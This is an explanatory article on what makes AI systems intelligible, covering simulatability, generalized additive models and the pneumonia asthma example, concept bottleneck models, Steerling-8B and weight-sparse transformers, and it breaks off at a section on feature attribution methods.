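# Intelligible and Predictable AI Systems as a Route to Trustworthiness

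## What makes an AI system intelligible?

An AI system is intelligible to the extent that a person can tell which factors caused its output and can predict how the output would change if the input changed. For example, a loan officer understands a credit-scoring system if she knows that it rejected an applicant because of his debts and would have approved him with half the debt. Few AI systems are intelligible because most current ones are produced by an automatic fitting process, so there are no written rules in which to look up the reasons for an output. Researchers also call the subject interpretability, explainability or transparency, and they use those words loosely. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Zachary Lipton (2016) looked for a shared definition of interpretability and concluded that the word covers several distinct ideas.

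A model is a program that turns inputs into outputs using numbers a computer has fitted to example data. A feature is one piece of the input the model uses, such as an applicant's income or the presence of the word "dull" in a review. A neural network is a model built from many layers of simple arithmetic, often with billions of fitted numbers. Its activations are the intermediate numbers it computes while processing a particular input. A language model is a neural network that generates text, and a prompt is the text someone gives it.

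### Weld and Bansal's definition

Daniel Weld and Gagan Bansal (2018), in *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence*, call a model intelligible to the degree that a user can predict how changing a feature will change the output, and can also "reliably modify that response curve". The prediction may concern a counterfactual, which is a version of the input that differs in a stated way (what if the applicant had earned more?), or a perturbation, which is a deliberate change made to see what happens. Modification gives the user control over the model, so a doctor who finds that a risk model treats asthma as lowering a patient's risk should be able to remove that effect and know what the model will do afterwards. In later tests with human subjects, researchers mostly measured prediction and not modification.

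The definition is explicitly relative to a user in *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries* (Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026). A model is interpretable to a given person only if it belongs to a class of models that the person can reason about, so someone who thinks only in straight-line relationships needs a linear model. Barbiero and colleagues also state output prediction as a formal condition. If the input is translated into the person's terms, the person's prediction must match the model's translated output for every input. They regard this condition as necessary but not enough, because a person can predict a model's outputs without understanding how it works inside. Nobody can check the condition for every input, since even black-and-white images of ten by ten pixels number 2^100, or about 10^30. Any practical claim that people can predict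 a system therefore rests on a sample of inputs and depends a good deal on who chose it.

Weld and Bansal argue that even a system that scores well on its tests should be intelligible, mainly because the tests are incomplete. Designers may have given the system the wrong objective, as when a hiring model maximises productivity because nobody managed to write ethics and legality into the target. A feature may stand in for something missing from the data, which is how one pneumonia model came to rate asthma patients as low-risk. Conditions after release may drift away from those in training. A person who can predict the system's responses has a chance of noticing these problems. Weld and Bansal add that users can correct intelligible systems more easily, that scientists can learn from them, that European data protection law calls for explanations, and that people accept decisions more readily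 when an explanation comes with them. This last reason is weaker than the others, since they also cite a finding that merely presenting an explanation for a claim makes people think the claim is more likely to be true, so a false explanation would increase acceptance too. Not every system needs to be intelligible. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, count postal-code sorting among the systems that do without explanations, either because errors do little harm or because long use has shown how the system behaves.

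### Predicting outputs and predicting changes

The rival criterion is simulatability, meaning that a person can work out what the model will output. In Lipton's strict version, the person must be able to take the input and the model's parameters and work through every calculation in a reasonable time. Size then matters more than type, so a linear model with a vast number of features, or a very deep decision tree, may be less transparent than a compact neural network. Lipton also notes that a large model can require little work for a single prediction. A balanced tree with 4,096 endpoints is too large to grasp as a whole, but any one input passes through only twelve yes-or-no questions.

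Doshi-Velez and Kim turned the idea into tests for human subjects. In forward simulation, a person receives an explanation and an input and must predict the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. In counterfactual simulation, the person also sees the original output and must say how to change the input to get a different, desired one. Peter Hase and Mohit Bansal (a different Bansal) changed the counterfactual task in *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020) because asking people for creative edits is hard to do at scale. In their version, the experimenter edits the input and the person predicts the model's new output. Later work has kept this version, and *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) still uses it. An explanation's counterfactual simulatability is how well an observer does this task when given the explanation. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) applied the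 measure to language models' own explanations. If an explanation implies nothing about the edited input, the case counts as one that no observer could simulate and is left out of the accuracy score.

Finding an edit that yields a desired output is a search problem, which is harder than predicting the effect of an edit someone else has chosen. It is also closer to what a refused loan applicant wants to know.

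Weld and Bansal prefer their criterion to simulatability because anyone who can predict a model's outputs can also predict how they change, but not the other way round. A person who can work out the output f(x) for the original input and f(x′) for the altered one can subtract to get the effect of the change, f(x′) − f(x). The converse fails because different models can share the same differences. Adding 5 to every output, for example, leaves all the differences unchanged, so a person who knows them still doesn't know the outputs. If that person is shown a single actual output f(x), however, they can work out any f(x′) by adding the known difference. Hase and Bansal's counterfactual test puts people in this position. The logical difference between the two criteria is therefore small. The main advantage of predicting changes is that it takes less work, because a person may be able to give the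 effect of one edit without adding up a thousand other terms.

### A worked example

A small model of film reviews shows the saving. The weights are invented. The model starts each review at −0.3 and adds a fixed weight for every word that it contains: great +1.6, cast +0.1, plot −0.1, not −0.5, slow −0.9, dull −1.7, and zero for any word outside this list. In symbols,

$$s(x) = b + \sum_i w_i x_i$$

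where *b* is the starting value, *w* a word's weight, and *x* is 1 if the word is present and 0 if it is absent. A score above zero means a positive review. "Great cast, slow plot" scores −0.3 + 1.6 + 0.1 − 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.4, so the model labels it positive.

| Edit to "Great cast, slow plot" | Change in score | New score | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omit "great" | −1.6 | −1.2 | negative |
| Omit "slow" | +0.9 | 1.3 | positive |
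| Replace "slow" with "dull" | −0.8 | −0.4 | negative |
| Replace "great" with "excellent" | −1.6 | −1.2 | negative |
| Add "not", so that the plot is "not slow" | −0.5 | −0.1 | negative |

In a linear model that scores reviews, deleting a word subtracts its weight from the score, and replacing it with another word changes the score by the difference between their weights. These effects are the same whatever other words the review contains, which is why Weld and Bansal consider linear models especially easy to understand, even with a vocabulary of thousands of words. In a neural network, the effect of deleting "slow" may depend on the rest of the review, in which case no single number can describe it.

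Many models of this kind convert the score s into a probability with the formula 1/(1 + e^(−s)), so the change in probability depends on the starting score as well as the word's weight. Omitting "slow" raises the probability of a positive review from about 60% to 79%. In a gushing review that starts at a score of 3.0, the same omission raises it from 95% to 98%.

Modification works here too, within limits. A user can set the weight of "not" to zero and know that the score of every review containing the word will rise by 0.5. This corrects the rating of the "not slow" review, but the model still rates "not great" as praise. Handling negation requires terms for pairs of words, which can be included in additive models, a more flexible family than linear models.

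### Stable, responsive, predictable

Two rows of the table show errors that should concern anyone who wants to use this model. Replacing "great" with "excellent" is a meaning-preserving perturbation, which leaves the correct answer unchanged, but it flips the label. Adding "not" lowers the score even though it makes the review more favourable. The user predicted both errors, so intelligibility is different from good behaviour. People often confuse three properties. Robustness is keeping the same behaviour under changes that should not matter. Responsiveness is changing the output when the correct answer changes. Predictability is a person's ability to foresee what the system will do in either case.

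A constant function, such as a model that labels every review positive, is perfectly robust and predictable but worthless. It is robust because no typo, rewording or attack will change its output, and predictable because the answer to every what-if question is "no change". It would get full marks on an evaluation that measured only these two properties, but it scores 50% on a test set with equal numbers of good and bad reviews.

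In one sense, a model can be perfectly robust only if it gives every input the same output. *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness* (2023) proves that any non-trivial classifier (a model that assigns labels) on real-valued features fails to be robust somewhere, however small the permitted perturbation. If two inputs get different labels, the label switches somewhere on the path between them, and at that point the tiniest step is enough to change it. A sensible robustness requirement therefore needs an exception for places where the right answer really does change, and someone has to specify where those places are.

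*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) showed that an image classifier can fail by being too stable. Most work on adversarial images, which attackers craft to fool a classifier, concerns models that change their answer when they should not. This paper looked for models that keep their answer when they should change it, for instance after a handwritten 3 is turned into a 5 by altering twenty pixels. One classifier was mathematically guaranteed, on 87% of test images, to keep the correct label under any perturbation up to a stated size. On hand-made images that stayed within that size but had become a different digit to human eyes, the classifier agreed with people 12% of the time. The guarantee still held, but it covered changes that should have altered the classifier's answer. *Measuring Stability and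 Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) similarly requires a language model to keep its answer when a question is reworded, and to refuse or flag a question that an edit has made unanswerable.

Systems with the same average performance can also differ in how predictable they are. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) illustrates this with six imaginary self-driving systems that all succeed to the same degree, 62.5%. One system's failures depend on how winding the road is, while those of two others follow no simple pattern. A passenger can use the first system sensibly by keeping it off mountain roads. She predicts only whether it will succeed, not its route or steering, and she does not need to know why it fails. This is less than Weld and Bansal ask for, but it may be all that some users need.

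If a system is both robust and responsive, so that it always gives the right answer, then anyone who knows the right answer can predict its output without knowing how it works. Hase and Bansal balanced their test items between cases the model got right and cases it got wrong, so that people could not score well just by guessing the true label. Predicting a system this way doesn't work when people don't know the right answer, which is often why they consult an AI system.

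### Why this output and not another?

A what-if question starts from a change to the input, but people asking for reasons usually start from an output they did not expect. Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, reviewed work from philosophy and psychology and found wide agreement that such questions are contrastive, so "why P?" means "why P rather than Q?" even when nobody mentions Q. What happened, P, is called the fact, and the alternative, Q, is called the foil. In his example, someone asks why Elizabeth opened the door. "Because she was hot" is a good answer if the foil is leaving the door closed, but a bad one if the foil is turning on the air conditioning, because being hot would explain that just as well.

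A foil is a different output, whereas a counterfactual is a different input. A contrastive explanation identifies which features of the input, if changed, would have produced the foil. Miller imagines a system that sorts pictures of arthropods by their body parts. It labels one picture a beetle rather than a spider because the animal has six legs and spiders have eight. Flies also have six legs, so the explanation for choosing beetle rather than fly is the number of eyes, which in Miller's simplified table is two for beetles and five for flies. Neither explanation lists every feature of a beetle. The philosopher Peter Lipton, whom Miller cites, argued that contrastive questions are generally easier to answer because the explainer can leave out whatever the actual outcome and the foil have in common.

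The saving depends on the explainer guessing the foil correctly. The film-review model has only one possible foil for each output, because it labels every review either positive or negative. An image classifier with a thousand labels has 999. For a language model, the foil could be any other text it might have written, and "why did it say that?" may be about the content, the tone, the length, or the fact that it answered at all.

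### Easy to follow or accurate

The main difficulty with explanations also comes from leaving things out. Weld and Bansal observe that a good explanation should be both easy to understand and faithful, meaning that it reflects what determined the output, and that these two aims almost always conflict. *ExSum* (2022) describes the extremes. The most correct explanation of an output is the literal trace of the computation, which nobody can read for a large neural network, while a statement that no feature had any effect is easy to understand but completely wrong. Useful explanations lie in between, and *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016) treats the choice among them as an optimisation problem, in which the goal is to find a simple model that closely imitates the complex one around a given input while keeping its complexity, measured for example by the number of non-zero weights, low enough for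 people to understand.

No method can produce an explanation that is simpler than a model and matches it on every input. Rao (2025) proves this in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, measuring complexity by the length of the shortest program that computes a function. If an explanation matched the model everywhere, it would be the same function and so have the same shortest program. This result is close to true by definition, and a single mismatch does no harm if it occurs on an input that nobody will ever supply. Rao also shows that an explanation meant to hold only in one region of inputs can be much simpler than one meant to hold everywhere.

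Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, bring the quality of the system into the calculation. Their inequality, leaving aside small terms, is

$$\text{prediction error} + \text{length of explanation} \;\ge\; \text{complexity of the correct outputs}$$

where the explanation must be complete enough to reproduce the system's whole behaviour, the error is the logarithm of perplexity (a standard measure of how badly a model predicts text), and complexity is the average length of the shortest program that produces the correct output from the input. Roughly, a complete explanation of a system plus a list of corrections for its errors is itself such a program, so together they cannot be shorter than the shortest one. A system that does well in a complicated world must therefore have a long complete explanation. The result has force where outputs are long, as with a language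 model writing essays. It puts almost no limit on a loan model, because a yes or a no takes a single bit to write down. Suzuki and Wang conclude that explanations should cover only the parts of a system's behaviour that matter for the use at hand. That conclusion suits Weld and Bansal's definition, which is about predicting the effects of particular changes and never required a full account.

A partial explanation can match a system's outputs on ordinary inputs yet fail on altered ones, where intelligibility needs it most. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) warns that a simple model may reproduce a complex one's outputs almost perfectly while using entirely different features. The example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts have used to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear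 model to COMPAS scores, found that the linear model depended on race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. But most models of this type rely on age and criminal history and make no explicit use of race. If race is correlated with those features in the data, an imitation can use race and still match the original's scores. The two would then differ if the defendant's race were changed and everything else stayed the same.

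Weld and Bansal see two ways to make a system intelligible. The first is to build a model that people can read directly, such as a linear model over a small number of well-understood features. The user can see exactly what such a model does, but it performs much worse than a neural network when there are millions of features, as there are with text and images. The second is to keep the unreadable model and explain it with a simpler one. This works with whatever system currently performs best, but the explanation may not be faithful, because it is a different model from the one that made the decision. To address this, they propose making explanations interactive, so that a user can change the foil (the alternative outcome the decision is compared with), ask for more detail, or edit the input and run the system again. Running the system again avoids the fidelity problem because the answer comes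 from the original model, but it answers only one what-if question at a time.

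## Can a model be built so that its responses can be read off?

The film-review model is readable because each word has a single weight, but a single weight often fits the data badly. A pneumonia patient's risk of dying hardly changes between the ages of 18 and 50 and then climbs steeply, so no fixed amount per year of age fits both age ranges. Generalized additive models (GAMs) replace each weight with a curve and still add up the results. A person can then work out how changing one input would change the total by comparing two points on that input's curve.

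### Adding up curves

A GAM has the form

$$g(E[y]) = \beta_0 + \sum_j f_j(x_j)$$

where *x*ⱼ is the value of feature *j*, *f*ⱼ is that feature's curve and β₀ is a starting value. The outcome is *y*. For a yes-or-no outcome such as death, its expected value E[y] is just the probability *p*. The function *g* converts the probability to a scale on which effects can add up without passing 0% or 100%. The usual choice is the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), where 0 means 50% and −2.2 means about 10%.

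In a GAM the effect of one feature can't depend on another, which is the trouble the film-review model had with "not great". The extended version, GA2M, adds terms for a short list *P* of feature pairs:

$$g(E[y]) = \beta_0 + \sum_j f_j(x_j) + \sum_{(i,j)\in P} f_{ij}(x_i, x_j)$$

A single-feature term can be drawn as a line on a graph and a pair term as a heat map, so people can read both. A three-feature term would need a solid block of colours, which is harder to read.

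Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, learn the curves with boosted trees. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions, and boosting means adding many small trees, each of which corrects some of the error left by the earlier ones. The procedure starts with flat curves and fits a tiny tree to the remaining errors using a single feature, such as age. The tree might split patients into those over 67 and the rest, with a small correction for each group. The procedure adds part of that correction to the age curve, moves on to the next feature, and cycles through the features repeatedly. Since each tree uses one feature, the sum of all the age trees depends only on age, and anyone can plot it as a staircase. Ordinary boosted trees mix several features in each tree, so their sum can't be plotted as a separate staircase for each feature.

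The program then ranks every possible pair by how much of the leftover error it would explain and adds the best ones, using held-back data to decide how many. Caruana and colleagues also repeat the fit on up to 100 random resamples of the patients and average the results. They use the spread between the repeats to draw error bars on each curve.

The table shows a GA2M applied to one pneumonia patient, using invented numbers. The last column shows what the model would output if the patient had been breathing 24 times a minute instead of 40.

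| Term | As admitted | Slower breathing |
|---|---|---|
| Starting value | −2.20 | −2.20 |
| Age, 75 | +0.10 | +0.10 |
| Asthma, yes | −0.30 | −0.30 |
| Breathing rate | +0.50 | −0.15 |
| Blood urea nitrogen, 60 | +0.45 | +0.45 |
| Temperature, 38 °C | −0.05 | −0.05 |
| Age and breathing rate together | +0.10 | −0.05 |
| Total log-odds | −1.40 | −2.20 |
| Probability of death | 19.8% | 10.0% |

Only two rows change, so a reader can work out the drop of 0.80 from two graphs. The drop is the same for every 75-year-old whose breathing rate differs in this way, whatever else is wrong with them. The change in probability varies, as it did with the film reviews. For example, a patient who starts at −4.0 goes from 1.8% to 0.8%.

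### The asthma curve

In the mid-1990s, a large American project compared machine-learning methods for predicting which pneumonia patients would die. The idea was that hospitals would admit the high-risk patients and treat the others at home, which is cheaper and, for people at low risk, safer. Neural networks were the most accurate. On one dataset, as Caruana and colleagues recount, a neural network reached an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, the standard linear model for yes-or-no outcomes. (AUC is the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen patient who died a higher risk than a randomly chosen survivor. Guessing scores 0.5.)

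Another method in the project produced written rules, one of which was that patients with asthma were less likely to die of pneumonia. The pattern in the data was real, because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with a history of asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment was so effective that they died less often than other patients. A hospital that used the rule to send these patients home would have taken away the treatment that was keeping their death rate low.

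The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same thing. They knew several ways to correct this, such as retraining without the asthma patients, but decided against using the networks because they could not find out what else needed correcting. Pregnant women, for instance, might also have received aggressive treatment, and a network could have learned that pregnancy lowers risk. The researchers used logistic regression instead. It had also learned the asthma pattern, but as a single weight that a person could change.

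Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues fitted a GA2M to one of the project's datasets, with 14,199 patients and 46 features. The model has 56 terms, with one curve for each feature and one term for each of ten feature pairs, out of 1,035 possible pairs. Asthma lowers the predicted risk in this model as well, and the effect is visible in its graph. An expert can delete the asthma term or redraw it so that asthma raises the risk. For the invented patient above, deleting it moves the prediction from 19.8% to 25.0%, and redrawing it at +0.30 gives 31.0%. Caruana and colleagues shift each curve to average zero over the training patients, so deleting one doesn't raise or lower predictions overall.

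This is a very clear example of reliable modification, the second half of Weld and Bansal's definition. The expert still had to choose the +0.30, because too few patients with asthma went without the extra care for the data to supply a good value. Weld and Bansal also suggest a different repair, adding a feature for whether a lung specialist had recently seen the patient and then retraining. The asthma curve would then probably turn upwards without being edited, provided that somebody had recorded those visits.

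The graphs also showed patterns that the original project had missed. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain both lower the predicted risk, perhaps because those patients get care sooner. In a conference abstract, *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, Caruana adds heart disease to the list and says he believes the 1990s neural network had learned these patterns too. Nobody had noticed because the rule-based system happened to produce no rules about them. If he is right, the project had good reasons to be cautious that it didn't know about.

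The heart-rate graph revealed a fault in the data. The recorded rate was zero, the code for "normal or not measured", for 91% of patients, and no patient had a recorded rate between 40 and 120. Anyone can read off the model's response to a heart rate of 80, but no data support that part of the curve.

Whether the asthma pattern is an error depends on what the model is used for. Caruana (2022) points out in a set of lecture slides that the unrepaired model is right for a health insurer, who wants to know which patients will die under the usual care. The model needs repair before a doctor uses it to decide what care to give.

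### Curves that may only rise

The pneumonia model's age curve rises through old age and then drops after 100. Caruana and colleagues suspect that the drop is noise, since the dataset has very few patients over 95. In the 2022 slides, Caruana repairs it by enforcing monotonicity, meaning that the curve may move in only one direction as the feature rises. For a rising curve the condition is

$$f(a) \le f(b) \quad \text{whenever} \quad a \le b$$

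A training program can enforce this by rejecting any tree that would put a later step below an earlier one. Alternatively, a repair program can fix the finished curve by replacing each stretch that slopes the wrong way with its average.

A monotonicity constraint fixes the direction in which a model's output can move as an input increases, so people can know that direction without looking at a graph. If a lender's model has this constraint on debt, an applicant knows that paying off a loan will never count against her, although she doesn't know how much it will help. Designers can impose the same constraint on models that are otherwise unreadable, such as large collections of decision trees.

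The constraint has to cover every term that contains the feature. In the pneumonia model, the pair term for age and cancer is highest for the youngest cancer patients and falls with age. If it falls faster than the main age curve rises, a cancer patient's predicted risk goes down with age even though the main curve never does. Some features, such as body temperature, should have no constraint, because risk is higher both in patients who are too cold and in those with a very high fever. A constraint also can't supply information that the data lack. If a designer prevents the asthma term from lowering the predicted risk, the best fit will usually be a flat line, which is the same as deleting the term.

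### Does readability cost accuracy?

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues, in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, that courts, hospitals and lenders should not use an unreadable model where a readable one works as well. She distrusts explanations fitted to a black box afterwards, and she thinks the black box is usually unnecessary. When the data come as a table with meaningful columns, a carefully built readable model tends to be just as accurate. One of her examples predicts re-arrest with three if-then rules that use only age, sex and the number of past offences, and it is about as accurate as COMPAS on data from Florida. Her theoretical argument is that many different models often fit a dataset almost equally well, and when there are enough of them, some are likely to be simple.

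The usual objection to readable models is that they make more mistakes, and in medicine a mistake may kill someone. The gap between 0.77 and 0.86 in the 1990s study is a fair example, but the readable model there was linear, and Caruana and colleagues had a better one. They compared methods on the pneumonia data and on a much larger problem, predicting which of about 100,000 discharged patients would return to hospital within 30 days. The figures are AUC.

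| Model | Readable | Pneumonia deaths | Readmission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | yes | 0.8432 | 0.7523 |
| GAM | yes | 0.8542 | 0.7795 |
| GA2M | yes | 0.8576 | 0.7833 |
| Random forest (many averaged trees) | no | 0.8460 | 0.7671 |
| LogitBoost (boosted trees) | no | 0.8493 | 0.7835 |

GA2M scores highest on pneumonia and is 0.0002 behind on readmission, so on these two problems the readable model is about as accurate as the tree methods. The evidence on neural networks is thinner because the comparison doesn't include any. GA2M beats logistic regression by 0.014 on the pneumonia dataset, and in the 1990s study a neural network beat it by about 0.02 on the same dataset. There is no GA2M result for the other dataset, where the neural network led by 0.09. The GA2M figures are also from 2015, and most of the neural networks now designed for tables are newer. These results are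 consistent with Rudin's claim, but two hospital datasets can't establish it for tables in general.

GA2M's accuracy depends partly on the fine detail of its curves. When Caruana and colleagues replaced continuous features such as age with the ranges doctors had drawn up for the original study, AUC fell by about 0.01. Smoother curves, which are easier to remember, reduced the model's accuracy nearly to that of logistic regression. The jagged age curve jumps at 67 and again at 86, and a reader can predict both jumps from the curve without knowing their causes. The first may come from retirement and a change of health insurance, and the second from doctors treating the very old differently, but these are guesses.

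### What the graphs leave out

Correlated features make the curves harder to use than they look. In the readmission model, one patient has a predicted risk of 93%, and the four largest contributions come from overlapping counts of hospital stays: 40 in all, 19 in the last twelve months, 10 in the last six and 4 in the last three. They add 0.31, 0.30, 0.28 and 0.21 to the log-odds, which together triples the odds. Removing one stay from the last three months would lower all four counts, so a reader has to move along all four curves to find the new prediction. The names of these features make the overlap obvious, but often features only tend to move together, and then the reader has to know which other curves to move along, and how far.

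The curves also depend on which features were available. Caruana and colleagues warn that adding or removing a feature and retraining will shift the other curves. They also warn against reading the curves as showing causes. For another patient, the model predicts a high risk because of large doses of chemotherapy drugs. Withholding the drugs would lower the prediction but would not make the patient healthier.

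The readmission model has 3,956 features and 4,456 terms. To answer one what-if question, a reader needs only the graphs that contain the altered feature, and Caruana and colleagues estimate that fewer than 100 terms are relevant to a typical patient. But the asthma problem was found because somebody looked at the asthma term, and nobody is likely to look carefully through 4,456 graphs for similar problems. Sorting the graphs by importance helps, although Weld and Bansal note that there is no agreed way to measure importance and that the number of pair graphs can grow with the square of the number of features.

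This assumes that the features mean something to the reader. A curve for the brightness of one pixel would be accurate but useless. A language model's inputs are tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the effect of each depends on hundreds of others. To read such a model the way a doctor reads the asthma curve, people would first need meaningful features inside it.

### Named concepts inside the network

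Concept bottleneck models, which date from 2020, are an attempt to provide such features. One part of the network turns the input *x* into scores *c* for named concepts, and another part computes the output *y* from those scores:

$$x \rightarrow c \rightarrow y$$

A bird classifier might first score "red wings" and "long beak" and then choose a species from those scores. If the second step is linear, people can read it just as they read the film-review model, and a user who disagrees with a concept score can overwrite it. This design often reduces accuracy. The survey *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the bottleneck may discard useful information that no concept on the list covers. Designers can add a side channel to carry that information, but then part of the output depends on information that has no named concept.

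A concept score may also carry information beyond its concept. Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, point out that ordinary training makes each score good at predicting its concept but doesn't keep other information out. If a "sports" score also encodes the gender of the people in a text, setting it to zero will change outputs in ways that a reader who trusts the label won't expect. Almudévar and colleagues add a training penalty for any information in a score beyond its own concept.

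Most of this work was on images and tables. The position paper *From Found to Designed* (2026) observes that language-model researchers have only recently begun to build concepts into the core of a model, and urges them to treat this as a basic design choice, like how to split text into tokens.

### Steerling-8B

The largest attempt so far is a language model with eight billion parameters (fitted numbers), which the company Guide Labs released in February 2026. Guide Labs' announcement, *Steerling-8B* (2026), calls the model the first inherently interpretable language model, and a longer technical report, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, describes how it works. To build a list of concepts, Guide Labs had a language model tag millions of documents, grouped about 14 million distinct tags by meaning, and merged them into 33,732 named concepts. A second program then marked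 which concepts appear in each passage of the training text.

An ordinary language model computes a long list of numbers *h*, its hidden state, and converts it by a linear step into a score for every possible next token. Steerling-8B splits the hidden state before that step:

$$h = \hat{k} + \hat{u} + \varepsilon$$

Here *k̂* is a weighted sum of directions for the named concepts, *û* is a similar sum for about 100,000 further concepts that the model discovers during training, and ε is the remainder. Because the last step is linear, each token's score is exactly the sum of the contributions from the concepts and the remainder. After a later round of training, at most 32 named and 128 discovered concepts contribute to any one score.

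The exactness is less impressive than it sounds, because any quantity can be split exactly into chosen parts and a remainder. The size of the remainder is what matters, and Guide Labs trains the model to keep it small. In the technical report, concepts account for about 88% of the total size of the contributions. That figure combines the named and the discovered concepts, so a reader can't tell from it how much of the output depends on concepts that had a name from the start. The February announcement reports that removing the remainder had only a small effect on several benchmarks, but when Guide Labs tried training smaller models without one, the models lost so much capability that the company kept it.

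Guide Labs tested whether the names make sense to people. Nine annotators looked at lists of words unusually common in passages with a given concept, and in 55% of their responses they rated the list as a recognisable idea. Eight annotators then scored candidate names for the lists from 1 to 5 without knowing where each name had come from. The machine-written names averaged 3.98 and names by other people 3.50, while names borrowed from similar but different concepts scored 2.72 or lower. The machine-written names therefore fit the concepts well, but the annotators did not try to predict what Steerling-8B would write.

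It isn't clear that the concepts would help them do so. The readable part of Steerling-8B begins at the hidden state, after a large, ordinary neural network has processed the prompt. A user can read off exactly how a token's score would fall if the "risk and danger" contribution were removed, but not how that contribution would change if she reworded her question, which is the kind of change users make. In the pneumonia model, by contrast, the readable terms start from the patient's age and breathing rate. Guide Labs acknowledges that its guarantee covers particular questions about attribution and does not make the whole network transparent.

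Users can also steer the model towards a concept by adding that concept's direction to the hidden state. Guide Labs scored the results from 0 to 2 for the presence of the concept and, separately, for the quality of the text. In the first trained version, about a third of the concepts never became active, however strongly the researchers steered towards them. After further training that included steering, the model scored 1.25 for concept and 1.06 for quality. Naming the concept in the prompt, which Guide Labs tried only on the first version, had scored 0.91 and 1.59. Steering therefore made the concept stronger but the writing worse than prompting did, and the two methods were almost level on a combined score. Suppressing a concept by subtracting its direction also had side effects. Subtracting a concept about publishing made unrelated tokens such as "problem" more likely, because those tokens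 had negative scores on that concept, so Guide Labs had to restrict the subtraction to tokens with positive scores.

Steerling-8B averages 51.6% over seven capability benchmarks, compared with 48.2% for Llama 2 7B, 60.0% for Llama 3 8B and 67.3% for OLMo 2 7B. Guide Labs estimates that these and the other models in the comparison used 2 to 16 times as much computation in training, and describes Steerling-8B as within about 10% of their average. All the comparison models are old and small by the standards of late 2026. They also differ from Steerling-8B in data and design, so the gaps in score can't be attributed to the concepts alone.

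To estimate the penalty from adding the concept module, Guide Labs trained pairs of smaller models with and without it and concluded that the penalty is small and stays the same as models grow. This is plausible because the module makes up about 89% of the parameters in a ten-million-parameter model but only 4% in Steerling-8B. However, Steerling-8B used about 250 times as much computation as the largest model in these experiments, so the penalty at its size is an extrapolation.

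Other designs exist at a smaller scale. The August 2026 version of *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* lists Backpack models, which give each token a set of readable "sense" vectors, and PRISM, which builds each prediction from a few learned prototypes, each tied to a group of similar training examples.

### Networks with most connections removed

Another approach is to make the network itself readable, including the part between the prompt and the hidden state. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) took this approach at OpenAI in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, training small language models on Python code with nearly all their weights set to zero. After each training step, the program keeps only the largest weights in each part of the network and zeroes the others. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand is nonzero. Each internal unit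 then has only a few connections, which a person may be able to follow.

Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks, such as choosing whether to close a quotation with a single or a double quote. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of units, or circuit, that could still do it when every other unit was frozen at its average activation. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary dense model that predicts text equally well. Disabling only the circuit badly damaged performance on the task.

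The quote-closing circuit has nine connections. One unit responds to any opening quote, another is positive for a double quote and negative for a single one, and a later step copies the second unit's value to the place where the quote must close. Someone who knows this can predict what will happen if the opening quote changes.

A second circuit gave a harder test of prediction. The model must close a list with one bracket if it is flat and two if it is nested inside another. The circuit detects opening brackets, averages that signal over all the text so far, and treats a high average as a sign of nesting. To use invented numbers, two opening brackets in ten tokens average 0.2, which might exceed the threshold, but the same two in forty tokens average 0.05, which might not. Gao and colleagues predicted from the circuit that a long enough nested list should make the model close one bracket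 too few, and that stray opening brackets in an earlier comment should make it close a flat list with two brackets. Both predictions held in the full model.

This is the kind of evidence that Weld and Bansal's definition requires, because people studied the mechanism and predicted that a specific edit to the input would produce a wrong answer. But there is little of it. The forecasters were the researchers who had found the circuit, and they did not compare themselves with people who had only watched the model's behaviour. They chose the three circuits they studied closely because those looked simple. Each took about a day of a researcher's work, and the bracket circuit needed some tidying by hand. The long-list trick also fooled dense models of similar ability, so what the researchers learned from the readable model carried over to unreadable ones.

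A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), examines single weights and finds that a substantial fraction of the surviving ones can be explained individually, a far larger fraction than in dense models. The models are still small; Pythia-70m, one of the dense models used for comparison, has 70 million parameters.

The main obstacle is the amount of computation required. Gao and colleagues estimate that a sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much as a dense model of equal ability, and they had trouble keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They don't expect the method to produce a readable frontier model. One alternative they tried was to train a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with "bridges" that translate the activations of each into those of the other. They gave the dense model some code with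 an opening double quote, changed the quote-type signal in the sparse model to "single", and used a bridge to apply the change to the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to close with a single quote. In a second task, which tested whether a line of code should end in a colon, the same procedure shifted the dense model's output in the intended direction but less strongly.

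## Do feature attribution scores predict how a model will respond?

Most models in use are neither additive nor sparse, so their outputs have to be explained after training. The most common method is feature attribution, which gives each input feature a score meant to show its contribution to an output. For a refused loan, the scores might be +0.3 for income and −0.8 for debts. People naturally read such scores as predictions about what would happen if a feature changed. They expect that paying off some debt would help the applicant, and that changing a feature with a score of zero would make no difference. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) cites a clinical-trial study in which researchers took scores near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on patients' survival. Whether such readings are safe depends on how the scores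 are calculated.

### How LIME, SHAP and Integrated Gradients work

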